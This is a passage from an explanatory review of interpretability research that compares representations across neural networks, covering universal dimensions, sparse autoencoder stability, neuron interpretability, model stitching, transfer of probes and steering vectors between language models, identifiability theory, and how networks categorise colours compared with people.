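To compare two dimensions from different models, Mahner and colleagues treated each as a list of 22,248 values and squared the cosine similarity between the lists. An algorithm paired the two models' dimensions one to one. Since no value is negative, even unrelated lists have some similarity, especially if both contain many high values. The researchers therefore corrected each score for chance, as Gröger and colleagues did. To set the threshold, they shuffled the pictures 1,000 times and repeated the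 pairing each time. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, for example, becomes 0.33. A dimension's universality is the average of its corrected scores with the other 161 models.

The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from 0.0003 to 0.54. The practical maximum is below 1, because the method doesn't find exactly the same dimensions every time. When the researchers ran it repeatedly on one model, the typical agreement was 0.84, and the highest universality score was 64 per cent of that. The practical maximum is probably lower than 0.84, because retraining the model between runs would probably have reduced the agreement.

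The average does not show how a dimension's matches are distributed across models. A score of 0.5 could come from a moderate match in every model, or from a perfect match in half of them and none in the rest. Eighty per cent of the models had dimensions in both the most universal quarter and the least universal quarter.

Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored close to zero, so training seems necessary for the recurring dimensions to appear. By contrast, untrained language models that share an architecture can have high CKA scores. The ranking of the models changed little when the researchers used photographs of cluttered scenes; the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81.

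### Mostly kinds of object

The researchers asked people to label 1,059 of the dimensions. For each one, raters looked at the 64 pictures with the highest values and said whether the pictures shared a concept (such as a kind of object), a visual appearance, both or neither. Among the most universal dimensions, raters found a shared concept in 80 per cent, with or without a shared appearance, only a shared appearance in about 16 per cent, and neither in 4 per cent. Among the least universal dimensions, they found neither in 78 per cent.

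A calculation that did not rely on human judgement supports these labels. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, differences between kinds of object, such as dogs and chairs, accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation in values. In the least universal tenth, they accounted for only 29 per cent. With 12 pictures of each kind, random values would give about 8 per cent, so even the least universal dimensions partly reflect what the object is.

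Much of a model's geometry nevertheless comes from dimensions that few other models share and that people often can't interpret. When the researchers removed a dimension and measured how much less accurately the others reproduced the model's similarities, the loss in accuracy was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality. The dimensions that recur are therefore not simply the largest ones.

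Bigger and more accurate models did not have more universal dimensions. The correlation with universality was 0.08 for the number of weights and −0.04 for accuracy on ImageNet. This fits poorly with the idea that networks converge as they improve, although networks could share more neighbours without their dimensions becoming more alike. Among 25 networks with the same design and training pictures, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise from pictures had the least universal. The researchers found no significant effect of architecture, but they compared only 64 models, so architecture could still account for up to 29 per cent of the variation.

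The 50 dimensions also predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. Models with higher average universality predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.74, though this might partly reflect the difference between broadly trained models and those trained on narrow tasks. Within each model, where that difference plays no part, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted the recordings better than the other half. Dimensions that recur across models thus seem more likely to resemble something in the monkeys' visual system.

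### Where colour and texture might be shared

The share of dimensions that raters called purely visual stayed about the same from the least universal dimensions to the most universal. Some dimensions based on appearance therefore recur across networks, so these results don't imply that each network represents colour in its own way. But dimensions based on appearance aren't more likely to recur than others, as dimensions based on a kind of object are.

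Everyday photographs are a poor test of whether a network represents colour, because colour often correlates with the kind of object. A dimension that groups tomatoes, strawberries and cherries might reflect redness, fruit or both. With only 50 dimensions for the whole collection, colour may also contribute too little to the similarities between images to get its own dimension, even if a probe could still decode it from the activations.

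Which features recur also depends on the layer. Mahner and colleagues took their main results from the layer just before the output, where training a network to name objects does little to keep colour separate. When they repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, but fewer of them represented kinds of object. In AlexNet, first-layer units were the most likely to have partners. Networks might therefore share colour detectors in early layers and later combine colour with other properties in different ways. Taylor and Xu's results also suggest this. They found that the similarities among colours in late layers depended on the object, so there may be no single dimension for red to match across networks.

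### Two dictionaries for one network

A layer may encode more features than it has units, in which case pairing units can't find them all. Sparse autoencoders are designed to look for these extra features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and uses it to rewrite each activation vector as a sum:

activation vector ≈ a₁ × direction 1 + a₂ × direction 2 + …

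The amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are never negative, and nearly all are zero for any one input. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the original vector with only a few features.

Dictionaries from different networks are hard to compare because their directions belong to different activation spaces. According to Mahner and colleagues, Thasarathan and colleagues addressed this by training a single sparse autoencoder jointly on a small set of vision models to find directions that the models share. This method is good for finding shared features, but because it is designed to find them, it is a poor measure of how much two models have in common.

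Measuring how many features recur between networks requires a baseline for how well two dictionaries of features match when they describe the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. When each dictionary had about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

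Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied features that fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on activations from one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction within about 45 degrees of the feature's own (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Most features recurred either in almost every dictionary or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The average is much higher than the 30 per cent found for Llama, but that study used a different model and dictionaries eight times as large.

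The unstable features had less effect on the model. They were active for 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the model's predictions much less. Word fragments appeared in 38.9 per cent of automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

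Together, though, the unstable features in one dictionary covered nearly the same subspace as those in another. For example, suppose a network arranges hues in a circle on a plane, with red, green and blue 120 degrees apart. One autoencoder might learn those three directions, while another learns yellow, cyan and magenta, which lie halfway between them. Either dictionary can reproduce any hue by combining two neighbouring directions. But every direction in one is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the two dictionaries have no features in common.

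Failing to find a match for a feature in another network's dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the other network lacks the feature. The experimenter should first check that the feature recurs when the autoencoder is retrained on the same network, and then compare subspaces as well as single directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from many runs and keeping those most likely to recur. After brief further training, these dictionaries reproduced the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

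### Are single neurons good enough after all?

The units in a network's hidden layers, often called neurons, don't have this problem, because everyone who studies the same network finds the same neurons. Researchers had turned to learned dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

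Several papers in 2026 questioned this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder provides. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that most neurons in modern networks are understandable. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

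As Cammarata acknowledges, the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor considers. Evidence from a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, depends less on such choices. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a second model use short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The second model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

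In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to a model's output as well as by what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model added the name "John" for two inputs with little else in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper.

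Correlating activations would miss two neurons that add the same thing to the output in response to different inputs, so an experimenter should also compare the neurons' effects on the output. There is good reason to expect some neurons to match across networks, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own weighted sum of inputs. Rotating the layer's axes would therefore usually change what the network computes, which sets the axes of single neurons apart from arbitrary directions.

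But a neuron with only one job may share that job with other neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent related concepts. The number of neurons involved may also grow with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent), but about twenty times as many neurons.

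Older image networks may be a misleading guide to what neurons can do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that AlexNet's neurons were harder to interpret than the directions in which its activations vary most, and explained those activations less completely. Cammarata attributes similar problems in another early network, InceptionV1, to flaws in its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If AlexNet has comparable flaws, they might partly explain why 83 per cent of units in its first layer have a partner but only 8 per cent in its fourth do. Repeating the pairing with several copies of the improved InceptionV1 would test this.

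Such a test would work best between networks of the same size. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version had one neuron for cars in general where a large one had several for particular kinds of car. If the same happens with colour, a single neuron for red in a small network might correspond to separate neurons for crimson, scarlet and pink in a larger one. One-to-one pairing would match at most one of these and count the others as unique to the larger network. Predicting the red neuron's activity from a small group of neurons in the larger network could recover the correspondence.

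## Can something learned by one network be used inside another?

Researchers can also test whether something from one network still works when moved into another, which is a more demanding test than comparing the two side by side. They have done this with whole layers, probes, steering vectors and dictionaries of features.

### Joining two networks

Stitching joins the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B. The two networks may spread the same information over their units in different ways, so B's later layers can't use A's activation vectors directly. The experimenter therefore puts a small trainable map between them. Keeping the weights of both networks fixed, the experimenter trains the map to reduce the joined network's errors on labelled pictures, then compares the joined network's accuracy on new pictures with B's.

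The map usually multiplies the vector by a table of weights, M, and adds a constant vector, b:

vector for B = M × vector from A + b

A perfect map of this kind exists for the two factored networks introduced at the start. It turns A's vector for each of the four pictures into B's vector for the same picture. For the red circle, it turns (5, 3) into (8, 0).

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method with AlexNet as network B. They used three versions of network A, one trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places and one on both. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which the joined network's first guess was wrong. AlexNet on its own got 43 per cent wrong.

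| Joined after convolutional layer | A trained on ImageNet | A trained on places | A trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Second | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Third | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Fourth | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Fifth | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a map, the error was above 99 per cent. The first layers were interchangeable regardless of which pictures the networks were trained on, but the later layers of the places network had lost much of the information AlexNet needs. Joining two ImageNet networks at the fourth layer added only 3 points of error, even though only 8 per cent of fourth-layer units had a partner in another copy when Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared copies of AlexNet. This supports the suspicion that many of the unmatched units belong to groups that do match.

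*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) measures similarity by the stitching penalty, which is the joined network's error minus B's. For networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, the penalty was at most about 3 points at any layer. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) also found that a single map could match such networks surprisingly well. Bansal and colleagues then joined a network trained on labels to one that had learned its features from unlabelled pictures. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

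The two measures can disagree because a stitch discards whatever B doesn't use. If A's layer had 1,000 extra units of random noise, its CKA score with B would fall, but the map could give those units zero weight. The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers, and the stitched network can perform better than B alone. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000. Wide networks improved narrow ones, but not the reverse. Bansal and colleagues concluded that successful networks learn much the same representations, and that better networks learn better versions of them.

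The map might do the recognising itself, so the researchers kept it small and, as a control, joined an untrained network to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially in deep layers, so the map can't do all the recognising alone. But this control doesn't show whether A supplies the same information that B would normally use.

### A colour detector inside a digit reader

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this by joining networks trained to rely on different features. Their main images showed handwritten digits on backgrounds whose colour always matched the digit, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on. One network had learned to name digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so it could use only shape. Another had learned to name the background colour while the digits varied at random, and another had seen only plain colours without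 digits.

Smith and colleagues attached the early layers of each network to the later layers of the digit network, and trained the map between them on the main set. At all five places where they joined the layers, every joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone, including the one whose early layers came from the network trained only on plain colours. By the usual standard, the colour network and the digit network therefore had compatible representations.

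A network trained on colour may still carry some information about shape, which the map could have used. To rule this out, the researchers trained and tested the map on plain coloured pictures that contained no digits. The later layers came from a network that had learned greyscale digits, and the joined network had to answer "0" for red, "1" for green and so on. It was 100 per cent accurate wherever they joined the networks. The method also worked when they replaced network A with ten random vectors, one per class, with noise scattered around each.

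In these cases, the map only has to send ten clusters of vectors to ten places where B's later layers will give the right answers. If none of the clusters' average vectors is a weighted sum of the others, some linear map can send them to any ten vectors, so red can be mapped to 0 or to 1. Smith and colleagues also joined a network to itself and trained the map with shifted labels, so that a 7 had to come out as an 8. This worked, especially in the later layers. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the random clusters overlap.

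Results with larger networks were more mixed. Early layers trained on ImageNet beat a birdsong classifier's own accuracy of 78.0 per cent only when the join came just before the final classifier, where they reached 88.4 per cent. Random clusters scored below 5 per cent in the first two positions in an ImageNet network, but above 96 per cent in all the later ones. So the objection is most damaging for late layers, where the pictures of each category already form a cluster. It explains Lenc and Vedaldi's results for early layers less well.

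Failures are also ambiguous, because either no good map exists or training did not find it. According to Smith and colleagues, *Model Stitching*, a 2022 paper, had already found, unexpectedly, that late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. It is difficult to see how these layers could be at the same stage of processing.

### Pictures that one network cannot tell apart

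Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, reply that stitching can be repaired. For each training picture, they create a second one by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until network A's activation vector at the join is almost the same as for the original. If A responds only to colour, the picture made to match a red 0 will be red but need not contain a 0.

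They then train the map on the twins so that the joined network reproduces B's own response to each one. B doesn't detect a 0 in the red twin and gives another answer, so the map can't learn to link red with 0. If A and B respond to the same features, B will respond to the twin as it does to the original, and the map can learn a useful correspondence. The final test uses ordinary pictures.

One experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs. One version of network A was trained on photographs with added pixels whose colour gave away the category, while B was trained on ordinary ones. With the usual method, the two networks seemed very similar in deep layers, whether the map was trained to reproduce the correct labels, B's output or B's activation vectors. Matching B's internal activations is therefore not enough by itself to reveal the difference. With twins, the agreement fell quickly to chance as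 the join moved deeper, but it fell much less for a network that differed from B only in its starting weights. The twins made little difference when the map was trained to reproduce the correct labels, because that training did not depend on how B responded to them.

This deals well with the particular failure that Smith and colleagues found, but it may be too strict. The twins begin as noise and can look nothing like photographs. Two networks that use the same features in real pictures might respond differently to the twins, and the method would then give them a lower similarity score. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent standard of similarity to check the scores against.

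An experimenter who knows which features might be confused can use a simpler test. For example, they can give the joined network a 1 on a red background. If it outputs "0", the map has linked colour to digits.

### Carrying a steering vector and carrying a probe

Another safeguard is to fit the map on inputs that have nothing to do with the concept, and without any labels. The experimenter runs the same ordinary inputs through both networks and chooses M and b so that

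h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two networks' activation vectors for the same input. This map can't pair red with whatever category is convenient, because nothing in its training marks out red. The experimenter then takes a direction for red from A, carries it over, and tests it in B.

How to carry it depends on what it is for. Suppose v is a steering vector, so A's vector changes from h_A to h_A + v. The map sends the new vector to

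M(h_A + v) + b = (M h_A + b) + Mv

The part in brackets is B's original vector, so the change to make in B is Mv, which does not depend on the constant b.

The rule for probes is different. With weights w, A's probe gives each input the score w · h_A. In B, the probe has to get the same score from h_B, so we need a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Putting this into the score gives

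w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped. The term w · c only shifts the threshold.

The difference matters whenever the map stretches or skews the space. Suppose the first number in A's code represents colour and the second represents shape. In B, the first number is A's colour number plus twice its shape number, and the second is A's shape number. A's probe for colour is (1, 0), which reads the first number. The correct rule turns this probe into (1, −2), whereas the rule for steering vectors would leave it as (1, 0).

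| Picture | Vector in A | Vector in B | Score with (1, −2) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Green circle | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Green square | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | −1 | −3 |

The correctly carried probe is positive for red and negative for green. The incorrectly carried one is positive for circles and negative for squares, so a colour probe has become a shape probe. It is also a mistake to carry a steering vector like a probe. The steering vector that turns green into red is (2, 0) in both A and B, and in B it turns the green circle (1, 1) into the red circle (3, 1). Carried like a probe, it would become (2, −4) and turn the green circle into (3, −3), which doesn't match any picture in the table.

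The two rules give the same direction if M only rotates or reflects the space, possibly with one overall change of scale, and N exactly undoes M. Swapping the rows and columns of a rotation's or reflection's table reverses it, so Nᵀ then points every vector the same way as M does. This holds for the two factored networks from the start. The vector that turns green into red, (2, 2), becomes (4, 0), and the colour probe, (1, 1), becomes (1, 0), so both lie along B's unit 1.

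### Moving concepts between language models

Most transfers of this kind use language models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They fitted maps between the two models in each family, in both directions at once, with a penalty when the maps failed to undo each other.

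They first joined the models and measured the loss, which penalizes a model for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. The small GPT-2 had a loss of 3.07 on its own and the medium one 2.77. Joining early layers from the small model to late layers from the medium one gave a loss of 3.08, hardly worse than the small model alone. Joining the Gemma models raised the loss more, to 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two original models. No joined model did better than the smaller model in its pair.

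Transferring a sparse autoencoder requires both transfer rules, because each of its features has one direction that detects the feature in an activation vector and another that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the vector. Chen and colleagues transferred the first like a probe and the second like a steering vector. The transferred autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than those trained on the larger model. They were more useful as a starting point for further training, which reached about 90 per cent variance explained with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch, after counting the computation used to fit the map.

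Probes transferred well between models. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's activations, once the map had converted them, as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Steering vectors transferred less consistently. The researchers took vectors that make one Gemma model reply in another language and tested them in the other Gemma model, using 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The transferred vectors worked about as well as the model's own for some languages but had almost no effect for others. They tended to work better for more common languages.

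Dictionary features showed a similar split. Those that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred fairly well. Features for meanings, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or badly. A feature for red would be in the second group, so we might learn little about one colour word from success with another.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that such maps exist because models with the same tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens) and training data draw on one universal set of features. On this account, each model has fewer dimensions than these features occupy, so it represents the full set in a compressed form. If two models activate the same features to the same degree, a linear map plus a constant will approximately convert one model's vectors into the other's.

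In the main test, steering vectors transferred from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B kept their effect. In one example, a transferred vector turned a passage about religion and change into one about a dog-catcher and a puppy's obedience trial. A linear map also fitted the two models' sparse autoencoder dictionaries better than it fitted random numbers, but this result is hard to interpret. The calculation pairs features that have the same number in each dictionary, yet the dictionaries were trained separately, and nothing in that training puts their features in the same order.

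Both studies were limited to families of closely related models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred directions between families, using Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts and transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment both ways between each pair of models, for a total of 12 transfers.

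Sadeghi and Becker judged a probe by how often it scores a random example with the concept higher than a random one without it, so chance is 50 per cent. For example, if B's own probe scores 96 per cent and the borrowed one scores 90, the borrowed probe has kept 40 of the 46 points above chance, or 87 per cent. In the actual transfers, probes kept 81 to 91 per cent. For steering, they compared the borrowed vector with B's own at strengths that disturbed B's predictions on unrelated text equally. The borrowed vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of B's own. In 11 of the 12 transfers, the percentage kept was lower for steering than for probing.

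Each kind of direction transferred well only under its own rule. But the gap between probing and steering is less certain than these figures suggest. Nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. B's own probes were also close to perfect, which compresses the borrowed probes' scores towards the top of the scale. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent, though they still beat steering in nine cases. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the neutral ones, and some of the loss in steering may come from this poorer fit rather than from a difference between the models.

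*Convergence Without Understanding* reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It trained a probe on one language model's activations to predict whether that model would answer questions correctly, then used the same probe to predict another model's success. Accuracy was 66 per cent across pairs of 14 models and 800 questions. It was 55 per cent with shuffled labels, but always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9 per cent, so the probe improved on that baseline by only about 3 points. The paper's description of the method also doesn't mention a map between models, even though their activation vectors differ in length.

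The same paper then removed the information about correctness from the activations, and only 1.5 per cent of the answers changed. That figure comes from just five questions, the only ones that all 14 models solved. On 224 questions that at least ten models solved, 5.5 per cent of the answers changed. This is evidence that models can share information without relying on it, but an estimate of success is a special case. A model could represent that a question looks hard without using this to work out the answer, whereas it could hardly name the colour of a rose without using information about colour.

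### Has anyone moved "red" between vision models?

Transfers of a visual concept from one network to another appear to be rare. The experiments described here that moved probes and steering vectors between networks all used language models, and the stitching experiments on pictures moved whole layers rather than single concepts. The closest example to a transfer of colour is the work by Smith and colleagues, in which the map turned colours into digits.

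One could test this without much difficulty by fitting maps between two image encoders on ordinary photographs, carrying over a direction for red learned from circles in the first, and testing it in the second on squares, roses and cars. A good map for hues on plain squares probably exists between the vision-language models that Savietto and colleagues tested, but it could still fail on a car.

### When must two networks agree?

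Researchers can use theory to work out when a linear map between two networks must exist. The general question, called identifiability, is whether what a network learns to do determines its internal representation, or whether a different representation could do equally well.

Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks cannot identify the independent factors behind their data, such as colour and shape, from unlabelled data alone. Suppose that hue and elongation vary independently in a set of pictures, each following the same bell curve. If the two axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each new axis is a mixture of hue and elongation, and the two mixtures also vary independently and follow bell curves. A network that describes the pictures by these mixtures therefore accounts for the data exactly as well as one that describes them by hue and elongation.

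The proof applies to any independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, not only bell curves. There are infinitely many ways to mix such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the data stay the same. Some of these mixtures are curved, so two networks can both fit the data perfectly without a linear map connecting them. Learning separate factors for colour and shape requires something extra, such as labels or a restriction on the kind of network.

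Roeder and colleagues showed in 2021 that the outputs of a network can provide such a restriction. Many networks finish by comparing the last activation vector, f(x), with a vector of weights, g(y), for each possible label or token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so for any two labels

log [P(red) / P(green)] = f(x) · (g(red) − g(green))

Now take a second network, with vectors f′ and g′, that gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. The left side is the same in both networks, so the right sides must be equal too. Each pair of labels provides one equation of this kind. If there are as many independent equations as units in the layer, they can be solved for f(x), and the solution is

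f(x) = A f′(x)

with the same table of numbers, A, for every input. The two networks then agree up to a linear map.

Identical answers can fix more dimensions of the last layer when there are more labels. Five colour names have at most four independent differences between them, so identical answers fix at most four dimensions. With a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, they can fix several thousand. The map A may also stretch and skew the space, which is why probes and steering vectors generally need separate rules. The result covers only the last layer before the output, whereas the transfers described above mostly used layers nearer the middle.

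Real networks never have identical outputs, so it matters how the difference between them is measured. Suppose two language models give some token a probability of one in a million and one in a billion. The usual measure weights each token by its probability, so this difference barely affects it. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, and the equations above depend on the logarithms. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in 2025 that two networks can be arbitrarily close on the usual measure and still have representations that are far from linearly related. They also defined a stricter distance, based on differences between logarithms, and showed that networks close by that measure must have similar representations.

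*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) analyses stitching by starting from the representations instead of the outputs. It derives an upper limit on the joined network's error from how closely the two networks' tables of inner products agree. Under the theory's assumptions, good agreement therefore guarantees a good stitch, but a stitch can also be good without it, as the colour detector inside the digit reader shows.

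## Do networks organise colours and shapes as people do?

Different networks can represent colours in similar ways and still organise them quite differently from people. To compare networks with people, researchers need a description of how people see colours, usually either a map of the distances between colours or a set of colour categories.

The standard map is CIELAB, a colour space with three coordinates: lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. Its designers tried to make equal distances look like equal differences. In its simplest form, the distance between two colours is

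ΔE = √[(difference in lightness)² + (difference in green–red)² + (difference in blue–yellow)²]

A colour at (50, 60, 40), for example, is 5 units from one at (50, 57, 36). *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) puts the smallest difference people can notice under controlled conditions at about 2.3 units, so these two colours are about twice that far apart. Colours the same distance apart don't always look equally different, so newer formulas correct the distances.

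Colour words divide this continuous space into categories of unequal size. Researchers have long disputed whether these categories come from language, and de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) review the evidence on both sides in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*. Berlin and Kay argued in 1969 that eleven basic categories recur across languages. Babies who can't yet speak also pay more attention to a change of colour that crosses a category border than to one that doesn't. But children find colour names hard to learn, and categories differ between languages. A network that has never received a colour word is a useful test case because any colour categories it has must come from something other than those words.

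### Where does red end?

A network trained to name objects has no output for colour, so de Vries and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with a new classifier, keeping all the other weights fixed. They trained the classifier to sort pictures of a single coloured word into classes, each covering a narrow band of hues. They then tested it on hues between the bands and recorded where its output switched from one class to the next.

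A single test of this kind can't reveal a category, because any classifier has to switch its answer somewhere between the two bands. The researchers therefore repeated the test many times, shifting the bands slightly each time. Suppose the bands lie at 0 and 60 degrees on the hue circle and the answer switches at 30. Moving both bands by 10 degrees should move the switch to 40 if the network represents hue as an even scale, but leave it at 30 if a category border lies there.

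The switches gathered at about seven places around the circle. These places weren't perfectly fixed, but the results overlapped more with a simulation that had stable borders (74 per cent) than with one in which the borders moved with the bands (48 per cent). Larger ResNets had similar borders. As a check, a separate search began with 100 random sets of seven borders and kept the sets whose categories the network learned fastest. It ended with nearly the same borders, except between green and turquoise.

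Ten people then did a similar task, matching a central colour to one of seven discs whose hues varied between trials. The borders between their colour categories largely agreed with the network's. Both had narrow categories between red and yellow, and green was the widest. Some of this agreement may arise because green covers a long stretch of the hue circle, as with the bunched greens in the vision-language models described earlier.

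In the most interesting experiment on reuse, the researchers coloured in simple sketches of 14 kinds of object, two for each of the seven colour categories, and trained another classifier to name the objects. The classifier usually still recognised an object when its colour changed within the category, but in most cases accuracy dropped steeply once the colour crossed a border. It used shape to tell apart the two kinds of object in each category. The borders that the researchers had found with coloured words therefore also applied to filled shapes.

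They also trained a ResNet-18 on the same ImageNet pictures to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network had some stable colour borders, but they did not divide the hue circle as people do. The colours in the training pictures therefore can't be the whole explanation, although de Vries and colleagues found that grouping those colours efficiently might be part of it.

### How much do colour words add?

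In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) compared CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, with networks that learned from pictures alone. He trained a linear probe to pick the odd one out of four pictures that were identical except for the colour of one. The training colours were random, so the probe learned nothing about colour categories.

Two of the four test pictures showed a test colour, such as a reddish orange, while one showed a typical red and one a typical orange, so there was no right answer. If the probe picked the typical orange as the odd one out, the test colour counted as red. Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight colour categories and for 2,904 shapes, so that the result would not depend on any single shape. He then compared the winning categories with those that people had given to 209 standard colour chips.

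| Method | Chips placed in the same category as by people |
|---|---|
| Nearest typical colour in raw red, green and blue values | 68% |
| Networks trained on ImageNet | Up to 76% |
| CLIP, image layers only | Up to 89% |
| CLIP, choosing among eight captions | Up to 95% |

The method in the first row uses pixel values without a network, and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did no better. Much of the agreement between people and vision-only networks can therefore be obtained from pixel values alone. The networks did better than the pixel method when Akbarinia counted only confident answers, because its score fell to a third while theirs changed little. He concludes that colour categories don't depend on language but that colour words help to shape them. But CLIP also learned from many more pictures than the ImageNet networks, so its captions may not explain the whole gap between them.

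The training task mattered at least as much. Akbarinia tested 24 further networks with the same design and training pictures, each trained for a different task. Their best scores ranged from 16 to 82 per cent, where guessing would give 12.5. Networks that classified objects or scenes scored near the top, those that estimated depth or other three-dimensional properties scored in the middle, and those that removed noise or found edges in the flat image scored near chance. This counts against a special link between colour categories and naming objects. It also fits poorly with the result from de Vries and colleagues' scene network, though that network chose between only two answers and may have needed colour less.

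Two networks can place a chip in different categories without representing it very differently. Each chip's category is chosen from a profile that records how often the chip was classed as one colour rather than another, such as red rather than orange or green rather than blue. Across the layers of the ImageNet and CLIP networks, these profiles had an average correlation of 0.63, while only 54 per cent of the chosen categories matched. A correlation and a percentage aren't on the same scale, so we can't conclude from these figures alone that the profiles agree better than the categories. But a tiny change in profile can move a chip near a border into another category, which makes Akbarinia's reading plausible.

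Networks may resemble people partly because both are exposed to similar colours. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that people detect changes in hue better than changes in vividness, but only for orangish colours. It also reports that objects in several large image collections are overwhelmingly orangish, and that networks trained on such collections have a similar pattern of sensitivity to people's.

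### Partly red and partly orange

Putting each colour in a single category loses information, because most people would call some colours partly red and partly orange. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) uses COLIBRI, a model fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. It describes each colour by its degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories, so a colour might be 0.7 red and 0.3 orange.

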